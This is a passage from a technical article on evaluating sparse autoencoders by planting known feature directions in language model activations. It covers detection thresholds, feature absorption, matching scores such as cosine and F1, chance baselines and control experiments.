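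Such a vector depends heavily on its examples. Vectors from only eight stories per side told new stories apart well, but two vectors from separate sets of eight had a cosine similarity of 0.39–0.47. The similarity was 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories per side and exceeded 0.99 between two halves of the full set. High classification accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a direction is stable. The direction can also depend on the chosen opposite. For example, the direction for honesty as opposed to deception may differ from the one for honesty as opposed to tact.

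*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) offers a way to screen the vectors using the squared distance between the two class averages divided by the total variance within the classes. In synthetic data with a known feature, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. The number of other active features mattered much less.

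A classifier's weights are a poor substitute for the difference in averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that if a second feature overlaps with truth and varies independently of it, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. In the two-coordinate example, the difference in averages between tokens with and without the planted feature is exactly cd, but the weights of the ideal classifier, which is the best linear reader, have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with d. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions computed from statements about cities, adding the difference in averages moved the model 77% of the way from treating false statements as false to treating them as true, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction.

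Averages can also be wrong when the texts differ in more than the concept. If the honest characters in the stories also speak more formally, the vector will contain some formality. Scherbakov and colleagues reduced this risk by writing both stories in a pair from the same setup. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that the feature's direction and the best separating direction are the same when the feature is uncorrelated with all others, a condition researchers can't generally assume.

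A further difficulty, specific to hybrid tests, is that the model already represents the concept, so the background contains it on some tokens labeled as having no planted feature.

### When a planted direction overlaps with a natural one

Random plants can run into the same difficulty by accident. Suppose that d has a cosine similarity of ρ with the direction of some natural feature. A single latent pointing halfway between them has a cosine similarity of

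√((1 + ρ)/2)

with each. At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.97, and the latent can capture 95% of the squared length that either feature adds. A second latent would gain little, so an SAE with few latents to spare may well use one for both.

The answer key is then ambiguous. If the planted feature fires on 1% of tokens and the natural one independently on 5%, the shared latent fires on about 6%, and only one in six of those firings has a planted label. The latent's direction matches the planted feature almost perfectly, but most of its firings come from the natural feature. It is hard to call that a mistake when the two features are nearly the same. Even when the two directions are orthogonal (ρ = 0), a latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the planted one, just above the cut-off of 0.7 that Delisle and Tan used to match latents between runs.

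The experimenter can measure overlap before planting anything. The simplest way is to train a few SAEs on the clean copy and find the decoder direction closest to each candidate. By chance, the closest of the running example's 3,072 latents would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the candidate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives a rough idea of when a higher value becomes a problem. It compared latents from two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes and found that, above a cosine similarity of 0.5, similarity in direction predicted similarity in firing well (R² = 0.87). A candidate that close to an existing latent would probably share its firings.

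An SAE can miss natural features, so a second check should work without one. Scale the best linear reader to

w = S⁻¹d / (d′S⁻¹d)

so that each planted firing would add exactly c to the reading. Then subtract the average activation from each clean token, apply w, and count how many readings exceed c/2. If there are more than for other candidates with a similar signal-to-noise ratio, look at the texts. A common subject among the highest readings would be a sign that a natural feature lies close to d.

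Simply throwing out every candidate with high overlap has a cost, since it favours directions where the model stores little, which may be the quiet ones. It is better to record the overlap of each plant and report recovery separately for high and low values. The experimenter can also set the overlap on purpose. Given a decoder direction v from a clean SAE and a random direction u at right angles to it, the plant

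d = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)u

has a cosine similarity of exactly ρ with v. Repeating the test with ρ at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would show how different a new feature must be before it gets its own latent.

### Directions from an existing SAE

*Beyond a Bag of Features* reverses the design of a hybrid test by simulating activations from an SAE's decoder directions. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak took the directions from a 16,000-latent dictionary for layer 9 of Gemma-3-270M in Gemma Scope, a collection of released SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They filtered the directions to keep pairwise cosine similarities below 0.2, then used 500, 1,500 or 2,500 of them as true features in a 640-dimensional space. Each simulated activation was the sum of its active features, all with strength 1. They trained SAEs with 20 to 10,000 latents on 50 million of these activations.

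Bolik and colleagues measured consistency rather than recovery. An SAE is consistent if, when features i and j are both active, the latents that fire are those that fire for i alone plus those that fire for j alone. Sufficiently wide SAEs usually met this standard. Results were worst at around 200 latents, and they got worse with more true features. Some very small SAEs also scored well, but the researchers warn that such an SAE may respond to many different inputs with the same few latents, which looks consistent without separating the features.

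The geometry in this experiment is less realistic than its origin suggests. The 0.2 filter removes the close neighbours that a real dictionary contains, and nearly any pair of random directions would pass it, since their typical cosine similarity in 640 dimensions is 0.04. The experiment also has no real background, so it makes no difference whether a direction is noisy or quiet in Gemma's own activations. With 2,500 features each firing 20% of the time, an average sample has 500 active features, compared with targets of 10 to 150 active latents for the released SAEs.

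In a hybrid test, directions taken from an SAE's decoder would have a realistic position relative to the background, but testing SAEs on them is circular. The selection excludes any features that SAE training misses, so a high score is weak evidence of how much of the model an SAE would recover. If the test compares several designs, it may favour the one that supplied the directions. The background adds to the circularity because the source SAE learned its directions from similar activations. A new SAE might learn many of them with nothing planted, and a match on the clean copy would then no longer be due to chance.

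SAE directions may also depend on how the SAE was trained, not just on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs trained from different random starts become less similar as the number of latents grows. Choosing the most important latents doesn't solve this problem. Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 failed to recur across runs, which they attribute to massive activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs cover curved structures with many latents that each respond to a small stretch. Planting one of these latents' directions by itself would turn part of a curve into a separate feature.

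Randomly timed firings would also ignore which latents normally fire together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that sums of decoder directions affected GPT-2 much as real activations do only when the active latents had both realistic firing rates and realistic angles to the strongest active latent. These sums scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 means that the model's responses to synthetic and real activations have identical distributions. Sums that matched only the firing rates scored 0.28.

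An experimenter can use an existing SAE less circularly by copying the statistics of its directions instead of the directions themselves. Results in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) suggest that these statistics lie somewhere between those of the two random choices. The paper found that the variances of a set of decoder directions along their own principal axes fall off as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 in a middle layer and about −0.25 in the first and last layers it examined. At the steeper slope, the 100th largest variance is 11% of the largest, whereas uniform directions would give nearly equal variances. The experimenter could draw plants from S^(a/2)g, where a = 0 gives uniform directions and a = 1 gives matched ones, and adjust a until the background's variance along the plants has about the same spread as along the decoder directions.

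## How often and how strongly a planted feature must fire to be found

For a fixed direction, the firing rate p and firing strength c determine how much evidence of the feature the data contain. A feature that is nearly undetectable in the statistics of the whole dataset can still be obvious on the tokens where it fires.

### The size of the signal

Along its own direction, a feature of constant strength contributes c on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is pc and its mean square is pc². If it fires independently of the background, the variance it adds is

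pc² − (pc)² = p(1 − p)c²

If the strength varies between firings, the added variance is p E[c²] − (p E[c])², where E is the average over firings.

The running example has 768 coordinates and activation lengths that average 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so the mean squared length is 28² + 5² = 809. This section lowers the firing strength from 7 to 5, which is closer to the limit of what a single latent can detect. If the feature fires with probability p = 0.01, it adds a variance of 0.25, or about 0.03% of the mean squared length.

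If the background averages to zero and varies equally in all directions, its variance along d is 809/768 = 1.05 and its standard deviation is 1.03. At a token where the feature fires, the firing moves the reading along d by 5/1.03, or 4.9 standard deviations.

Even so, many of a latent's firings can be false alarms because the feature is rare. Suppose the background readings follow a normal distribution and a latent fires whenever the reading exceeds c/2. In 100,000 tokens, the feature fires 1,000 times and the latent catches 993 of those firings. The latent also fires on 0.74% of the other 99,000 tokens, which is about 735 false alarms. The latent's precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is only 0.57.

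A higher threshold does better. The one that misclassifies the fewest tokens is

c/2 + (σ²/c) ln((1 − p)/p)

where σ² is the background variance along d. Here it equals 3.47. The latent then catches 93% of the firings with a precision of 0.96.

This improvement depends heavily on the normal distribution having thin tails. A Laplace distribution with the same variance produces large values more often, which would lower precision to 0.38 at half strength and 0.69 at the higher threshold. Real activations probably have heavy tails along many directions, since any natural feature that fires rarely and strongly produces them.

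The table uses the normal distribution and the half-strength threshold. Its last column anticipates the result on principal components below.

| Firing rate | Strength | Share of mean squared length | Shift in standard deviations | Precision | Tokens needed by principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 0.008% | 2.4 | 0.07 | 220,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.03% | 4.9 | 0.57 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 7 | 0.06% | 6.8 | 0.97 | 3,600 |
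| 0.1% | 5 | 0.003% | 4.9 | 0.12 | 1,400,000 |

Increasing the strength from 5 to 7 makes a feature that might be missed easy to find, so an experimenter who tests only one strength could get almost any result. In an uneven background, the shift also depends on the direction, as the covariance calculation in the previous section showed.

### What principal components can detect

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, is a useful baseline because mathematicians know exactly when it works in a simple background. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, consider data with equal variance in every direction except a few. With n samples in N dimensions, where n is at least N, chance alone makes some directions of the sample look more variable than others. A direction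 with extra variance stands out from these only if its added variance, relative to the background variance, exceeds

√(N/n)

Baik and colleagues proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data, which other mathematicians have proved.

In the running example, the relative added variance is 0.25/1.05, or about 0.235. The planted direction therefore stands out once the sample has more than 768/0.235² ≈ 14,000 tokens, about 140 of them with the feature. With five million tokens it stands out clearly, because the largest variance in the sample is 1.24 times the background variance, while chance alone would produce at most about 1.02 times. At that sample size, a feature of strength 5 could be detected even if it fired on as few as 0.05% of tokens. The number of tokens needed is proportional to 1/(p²c⁴), so halving the strength requires 16 times as many tokens.

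None of this applies to a real background, where variances are far from equal. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured 93% of the variance along one direction. The method fails even in a milder case. If the variance along the i-th principal direction is proportional to 1/i, as in the earlier example, the largest variance is 112 and the smallest is 0.15. Adding one feature can raise the largest variance by at most 0.25 and each of the others only as far as the next larger one, so no component stands out, however many tokens the experimenter collects.

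Sparse methods can still succeed because they use more than the variance. If 1% of tokens jump by 5 along a direction, the distribution along it has a long tail on one side. Its excess kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a normal distribution, would be 3.4 in the evenly spread Gaussian background. Whitening the data would equalise all the variances, so principal component analysis could not find the feature, but the jumps would remain. An SAE can use them because a single latent can reproduce each jump and stay at zero on the other tokens. Natural features presumably cause similar jumps, however, so a planted feature can be detectable and still not get a latent.

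### Competition for latents

An SAE without a latent for the planted feature leaves an error of about c² on every token where it fires. Averaged over all tokens, learning the feature therefore reduces the squared error by at most about

p E[c²]

which is 0.25 in the example. (For constant strength the exact figure is p(1 − p)c², because the decoder's constant vector b can already reproduce the feature's mean.)

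Suppose the example's SAE, with 3,072 latents of which 64 are active per token, explains 80% of the mean squared length, or 647. If the latents' contributions are roughly at right angles, the average latent accounts for 647/3,072 = 0.21, close to the planted feature's 0.25. The average latent fires on 2.1% of tokens and contributes about 10 each time, whereas the planted feature fires half as often and contributes 25. At a firing rate of 0.1%, the planted feature would contribute 0.025 averaged over all tokens, about an eighth of the average latent's 0.21. It could still get a latent, because the relevant comparison is with the least useful latent, not the average one.

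Sparsity adds a cost that depends on the design. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the best activation for a feature of strength c is c − λ/2, and the loss falls by

p(c − λ/2)²

A feature weaker than λ/2 brings no benefit, however often it fires. In a TopK SAE, the new latent must take one of the k places on every token where the feature fires. If the latent it displaces would have reduced the squared error by g, the net gain is about p(E[c²] − g). If active latents reduce the squared error by 10 on average, a feature of strength 5 should usually get a place. One of strength 2.5, whose squared strength is 6.25, would often be near the cut-off.

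An experimenter can separate these effects by planting groups of features with the same pc². For example, firing rates of 4%, 1% and 0.25%, paired with strengths of 2.5, 5 and 10 respectively, all give a pc² of 0.25. If recovery depended only on the potential reduction in squared error, the SAE would recover the groups equally well. But the L1 penalty and the TopK cut-off should each make it do better on the rare, strong group.

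### What width and L0 should do

A wider dictionary has room for less valuable latents, so it should recover rarer features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result of this kind. Rank all features by firing rate, and let T(m) be the sum of the firing rates of every feature after the m-th. A dictionary of m latents whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible then recovers every feature whose rate satisfies

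p ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. If firing rates fall off as i^(−α), with α greater than 1, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). At α = 2 this is the square root of m, so quadrupling the width doubles the number of guaranteed features.

An experimenter can't use the theorem to work out which firing rate is high enough, because it gives no value for C, and simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than it guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the number of active features is the same for every input and that no two features always fire together. It does predict that if an experimenter plants features at a range of firing rates, recovery should fall as the firing rate falls, and that this drop should happen at a lower firing rate in a wider SAE.

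Evidence from real models fits this prediction. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to persist. The true features of those models are unknown, so this is evidence that the directions are stable across SAE sizes but doesn't show that the SAEs recovered true features. On artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* found that the width needed to recover features grew exponentially with 1/h², where h is a measure of feature strength. When half the features were weaker or rarer than the rest, its training methods recovered that half less reliably.

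The effect of L0 is harder to predict, because both low and high values can hurt recovery. A larger k lowers the TopK cut-off and lets weaker features through. But if k exceeds the number of active features, the SAE can use the spare latents to reconstruct activations from mixtures of features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested this with 1,000 artificial features. Standard training recovered about 93% of them at k = 64 and 86.7% at k = 128.

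Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, report a related effect in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. They measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the figure fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, although reconstruction improved. Changing the SAE width from 3,072 to 12,288 made almost no difference. The cause seems to be that latents have similar scores near the cut-off. At the largest width and k, the lowest-scoring latent kept and the highest-scoring latent excluded had nearly equal scores on 54% of tokens, so a small change in wording could swap them. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

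This does not mean that raising k makes a given feature less reliable, because SAEs trained with different k learn different latents, and the rare ones in the k = 128 SAE may be weaker. A planted feature would show whether it does, because its firing rate and strength stay the same whatever k is. By the reasoning above, a feature of strength 5 should stay well above the cut-off as k grows, while one of strength 2.5 may gain a latent that fires unreliably.

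### Rare features and training time

A rare feature can remain unlearned even when a latent is free to represent it. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that a latent's decoder direction improves only on tokens where the latent is active, so the average update is proportional to the firing rate. If there are 10,000 features and the i-th most frequent fires at a rate proportional to 1/i, their simplified analysis implies that the slowest direction takes at least 10,000 times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent. With Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the ratio is at least 100.

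Their remedy divides each update by a measure of how active the latents are, which removes the dependence on firing rate in the simplified case. They combined this with a design that has no encoder and works out each input's active features in repeated steps. They tested the combined method on the synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, with 16,384 latents for 16,384 features, and it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than standard SAEs did. Since there was a latent for every feature, a shortage of latents can't explain the standard SAEs' lower scores. The inference method also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from faster learning.

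In a batch of 4,096 activations, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens appears about 41 times, but one that fires on 0.001% is absent from about 24 of every 25 batches. The early batches may matter most. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tracked how consistently each latent of an SAE for Pythia-160M responded to a single part of speech. Latents in the top 10% for consistency after 5% of training finished with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom 10%. If latents also settle early on planted features, they have few chances to learn a rare one before then. This may not apply to narrow features, though, because parts of speech are broad, common categories.

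Planting all features at the same rate hides these problems. Korznikov and colleagues ran their synthetic test with equal and unequal rates. In the equal-rate version, all 3,200 features fired on 0.625% of samples, and the TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. In the other, the base-10 logarithm of the firing rate was uniform between −5.5 and −1.2, to imitate the long tail of rates observed in practice. The average rate is almost the same in both versions, but half the features in the second fire on less than 0.045% of samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use unequal rates by default, following a power law, and let the average and spread of the strengths differ between features. A hybrid test should include several rates and strengths, and report recovery separately for each combination.

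### Independent and text-linked firing

So far, the planted feature has fired at random. This makes the test easy to interpret, because the feature has no systematic connection with any natural feature and appears in every kind of context. But real features depend on the text, fire in runs within a document, and coincide with other features far more often than chance would predict.

The experimenter can imitate this by linking the firing to a property of the text, for example by making the feature fire only in passages about cooking. But the model probably represents cooking too. If a natural feature with direction v and strength s is active on exactly the same tokens, the data contain only the sum cd + sv, and no method can tell the two apart. A latent that learned the sum would match the planted direction only partly, but that would not be a failure of the SAE.

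The link between the planted feature and the natural one must therefore be loose. For example, the planted feature could fire on 20% of cooking tokens and on a small share of other tokens, so that each feature sometimes appears without the other. Linked firing also makes interference systematic, because two features that depend on the same topic are repeatedly active together, whereas a planted feature that fires at random collides with a particular natural feature only occasionally. In an example of such interference from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, two features with opposite directions are active together, and the weaker one disappears from the encoder's output.

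To isolate the effect of linking features to the text, the experimenter should plant a second set with the same rates, strengths and kind of direction, but with random timing. Text-linked features, unlike random ones, also let a researcher check descriptions of the matching latents. If a feature was planted in texts about cooking, a description based on the texts where its matching latent fires should mention cooking.

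### A known parent and child

Suppose a latent in an SAE trained on the clean copy fires on 5% of tokens. The experimenter plants a feature that fires on a random fifth of those tokens and nowhere else, so its firing rate is 1%. The planted feature is a child of the natural feature behind that latent, because it appears only when its parent does. This situation produces absorption, the error from the dog and poodle example in which a specific latent takes over cases of a general one.

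Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated the cause in a small artificial dataset. They trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features, one firing 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE learned a latent for the common feature that did not fire when that rarer feature was active, and a latent for the rarer feature that pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

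The proof uses a family of SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly, with different degrees of absorption δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The parent's latent has encoder weights v − δd, and the child's latent has decoder direction d + δv. When both features are present with strength 1, the parent's latent takes the value 1 − δ and the child's takes the value 1. The L1 penalty is then proportional to 2 − δ, so it falls as absorption increases. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, as in the dog and poodle example, the penalty is proportional to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ increases.

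TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees a slot for another latent on every token where the child fires. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE. Varying the parent's strength or letting the child fire alone 5% of the time weakened absorption but didn't prevent it. When the child sometimes fired alone, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 with the child present and 1.00 without it.

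A hybrid test can detect absorption more directly than a test on natural features can. Chanin and colleagues had to train classifiers to detect a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B, then switch off latents to find which ones carried that information. In one SAE, a latent for words starting with S failed to fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" carried the first-letter information instead, although its cosine similarity with the classifier's direction was only 0.12. The method stopped working after layer 17 because by then the model had moved the letter information to another token.

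An experimenter who plants the child can run the trained SAE on the same token with and without it. If the parent's latent fires only when the child is absent, and the child's latent points partly along the parent's direction, the SAE has absorbed the parent. This test works at any layer. A control in which the child fires at random, with the same rate, strength and direction, shows how much of the effect is due to the hierarchy.

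The parent is the weak point because it was identified by an SAE, so it may already be a mixture or have exceptions of its own. The experimenter can plant both features, which makes the parent's direction and firing exact, but then the parent is no longer natural. Alternatively, the experimenter can plant the parent instead of the child, by adding a feature that fires whenever any of ten chosen natural latents fires, and also on some other tokens. Any absorption then adds the planted direction to the latents for the natural children, where the experimenter can measure it exactly.

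Scoring a child by direction alone can be misleading. Peng and colleagues note that if the parent is always active with the child, the same activation has many exact descriptions:

sv + cd = (s + βc)v + c(d − βv)

for any β of zero or more. A latent with direction d − βv would fire on exactly the right tokens and still match d poorly, so the firing pattern is the safer guide here.

Researchers disagree about whether wider dictionaries would eliminate absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and at low L0. Peng and colleagues predict that parents lost as an SAE grows will return once it is large enough. They found examples of this for the first letters of words, but their larger SAEs also had a larger k. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same k, the parents were no longer lost. Both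 sets of results therefore suggest that low L0 contributes to absorption, but the effect of width remains uncertain. An experimenter could plant parents and children with fixed firing rates, then vary width and L0 separately on the same data.

A child feature can also be missed without being absorbed. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial nested features and found neither complete recovery nor merged features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical best match for a true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might behave differently. Still, they show that training can stop far from the solution that minimises the loss, so a hybrid test should look for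 the specific pattern of absorption rather than infer it from a low recovery score.

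## Scoring recovery and ruling out false matches

Scoring a hybrid test means pairing each planted feature with a latent, measuring how well the two agree, and comparing that agreement with the level expected by chance.

### Matching by direction

The simplest score is the nearest-latent cosine, the highest cosine similarity between the planted direction and any decoder direction:

maxⱼ (dᵢ · wⱼ)

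Korznikov and colleagues use this score on generated data. A hybrid test should keep the sign of the cosine. Planted strengths are positive and a latent's activation is never negative, so a latent with the opposite direction can't represent the feature.

The nearest-latent cosine can match one latent to several features. Suppose latent 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with each of two planted features, while latent 2 has 0.1 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The average nearest-latent cosine is 0.8, although the SAE has not separated the features. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity in which each latent serves at most one feature. Here it gives latent 1 to the first feature and latent 2 to the second, for an average of 0.5. This average is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), even when the similarities are cosines.

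One-to-one matching can hide the reason for a low score. Bal lets features share a latent, because finding one latent that best matches several features is informative about the dictionary. Bal searched a GPT-2 SAE for 83 concepts and found that one latent was the nearest match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A hybrid test can report the average score both with one-to-one matching and with sharing allowed. A large gap between the two would mean that planted features are sharing latents.

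### Matching by firing

The labels on the held-out tokens allow a second comparison. Precision, as before, is the share of a latent's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of the planted feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows eight invented tokens, with the strength of one planted feature and the activations of two latents.

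| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Cosine with d | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | | |
| Latent A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Latent B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Latent A has almost exactly the right direction, but only one of its three firings is correct, and it misses three of the four planted instances. Latent B fires on all four, with one false positive, although its direction is poor. A score based on direction alone would pick A, even though A is a poor detector of the feature.

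F1 doesn't take into account how strongly a latent fires. The cosine between the two rows of activations does, and it is 0.43 for A and 0.96 for B. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that this activation similarity and the similarity of decoder directions don't constrain each other. Even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation exactly, two latents can score 1 on either measure and 0 on the other.

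Their analysis of splitting shows how this can happen to a planted feature. If four latents all have the planted direction and each fires on a different quarter of the feature's occurrences, each has a cosine and a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. If the feature's strength is constant, each has an activation similarity of 0.5. The SAE has found the direction, but no single latent fires on all of the feature's occurrences. The experimenter should therefore count a feature as fully recovered only when the same latent passes the tests for both direction and firing.

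### An audit of matched latents

In July 2026, Bal tested how often a match in direction fails in practice. The test used the small artificial model mentioned earlier, which was trained to store 32 features in eight dimensions but represented only 22 of them. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and found the nearest latent for each of the 22 features, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each feature by itself 500 times, switched off the matching latent and measured the effect on the model's output.

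The matching latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features in the poor SAE (k = 13) and for two in the better one (k = 4), so switching it off had no effect. Bal calls such matches causally inert.

The paper's abstract describes the 17 latents as features that passed the usual cosine cut-off of 0.90, but its text identifies only one inert match above the cut-off, at 0.92. SAEs with k = 13 recovered an average of only 11% of the 22 features at that cut-off, so most of the 17 latents probably had the wrong direction as well. Bal later repeated the experiment with training settings chosen to make the results exactly repeatable. In the k = 13 SAE, 18 of the 22 features passed the cut-off, and three of those were inert. In the k = 4 SAE, all 22 passed and two were inert.

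The five inert matches in the repeat are the stronger evidence, as their cosines ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998. All five came from features with opposite directions that shared a latent. A signed cosine would have rejected them. The firing check is still necessary because a signed cosine would not reject a latent that points the right way but repeatedly fails to make the top k. The check needs only one pass of the held-out tokens through the encoder.

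Some inert latents could still be useful for steering, because a latent that fails to detect a feature can still have a direction that controls it. When Bal forced the five latents on with the sign reversed, they raised the output for the missing feature and changed little else.

### What chance alone would produce

With thousands of latents to choose from, even a random dictionary contains something that resembles a planted direction. If the sign is ignored, the best cosine between a fixed direction and m random ones in D dimensions is roughly

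√(2 ln(2m) / D)

For m = 16,384 and D = 768 this gives 0.16. The formula gives a slight overestimate, and the average would be about 0.15, or 0.14 if the sign is kept. In the running example, with 3,072 latents, the highest absolute cosine across 100 planted features would be about 0.17. By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 would be overwhelming evidence that the SAE had learned something about the feature.

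Unlike random directions, those in a trained dictionary tend to align with the directions in which the activations vary most, and so do planted directions drawn to match the covariance. If both sets follow the covariance in the earlier 1/i example, the best match among 3,072 latents would typically have a cosine of about 0.4 with a planted direction that the SAE was never trained on. The cosine could be higher if the planted direction happens to lie near a natural feature.

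No formula covers these cases, because the chance score depends on what the SAE has learned about the background. The experimenter has to measure it by scoring the same planted directions against an SAE trained with the same settings on the clean copy. A feature that scores 0.45 after planting and 0.43 on the clean copy has not been found. Scoring 100 planted features against three such SAEs gives 300 chance scores, enough to set a cut-off that about 1% of them exceed.

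A latent's firing can also partly match a feature's by chance. A latent that fires on a share q of tokens, independently of a feature with firing rate p, has a precision of p and a recall of q, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q). A latent that is always on therefore gets an F1 of 0.02 when p = 1% and 0.33 when p = 20%. Its recall is 1 in both cases, so recall should never be reported alone.

Choosing the best match can inflate a score. Yang studied how consistently latents respond to one part of speech. One method used the Hungarian algorithm to pair early and late latents by their activations, then correlated their consistency scores. Near the start of training, when the latents had no stable identity and the correlation should have been about 0, this method gave 0.30. The consistency scores came from the same activations as the matching, so the method tended to pair latents with similar scores. Yang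 therefore followed each latent by its index. In a hybrid test, the experimenter can choose the best latent on half of the held-out documents and calculate its F1 on the other half.

Chance levels also vary between SAE designs. Before the latents had settled, the average activation similarity of Yang's matched pairs was 0.13 for a TopK SAE and 0.68 for one with an L1 penalty. The L1 SAE had about 1,000 of its 2,048 latents active on each token, and latents that are active so often overlap a lot even when they are unrelated. Comparing designs therefore requires a separate clean-copy SAE for each one.

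### Further controls

Other controls help to explain why an SAE found or missed a planted feature.

**Decoy directions.** The experimenter draws another 100 directions the same way but never plants them. Any match with one of these decoys is false. Decoys require no extra training, unlike the clean copy, so every run can include them. They can't be used to tell whether a particular planted direction was already close to a natural one.

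**Shuffled labels.** The experimenter swaps the planted labels between held-out documents and repeats the entire search for the best latent. The F1 of the best match is the chance level for a search over thousands of latents. Each document's labels move as a block to keep runs of firings intact. This matters when the firing depends on the text, because shuffling individual tokens would break up the runs and could make the chance level look too low.

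A supervised probe, a linear classifier trained on the true labels, gives an approximate ceiling on how accurately an SAE latent can fire for a feature. If the probe and the SAE both fail, the feature may be too weak for any linear encoder to detect. If only the SAE fails, its training is the more likely cause. For the feature of strength 5 in the previous section, the best threshold gives an F1 of about 0.94 in a normally distributed background, so an SAE that reaches 0.90 is close to the ceiling. This ceiling applies to ordinary encoders, which compute one linear projection per latent. A matching-pursuit SAE subtracts other features before computing the projection, so it might do better than the probe.

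**Several seeds.** Evaluating one SAE on more text can't show how much a new training run would change the result. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained from five random starts and measured how much their disagreement differed between stories about animals and stories about families. The standard error due to the random starts was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 due to the choice of documents. Rounding can also change results near a cut-off. With the same code and library version, Bal's k = 13 SAE had 18 recovered features and three inert ones on Linux, but 19 recovered and four inert on Windows.

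Plotting recovery over a range of planted strengths shows where recovery begins and where it levels off. The curve can also show differences between two methods with the same average recovery. For example, one may find weak features but miss some strong ones.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Another control limits what the SAE can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of restricted SAE on real activations. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random while the thresholds and the decoder were trained.

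The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token. Classification is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
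| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim, that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, depends on choosing the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder comes close on classification but does clearly worse on editing, while the decoder kept near its start does the reverse. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on classification in 21 and on editing in 20. Full training therefore usually helps, but the gaps on classification and editing are small enough that a good score on either is weak evidence of learned directions.

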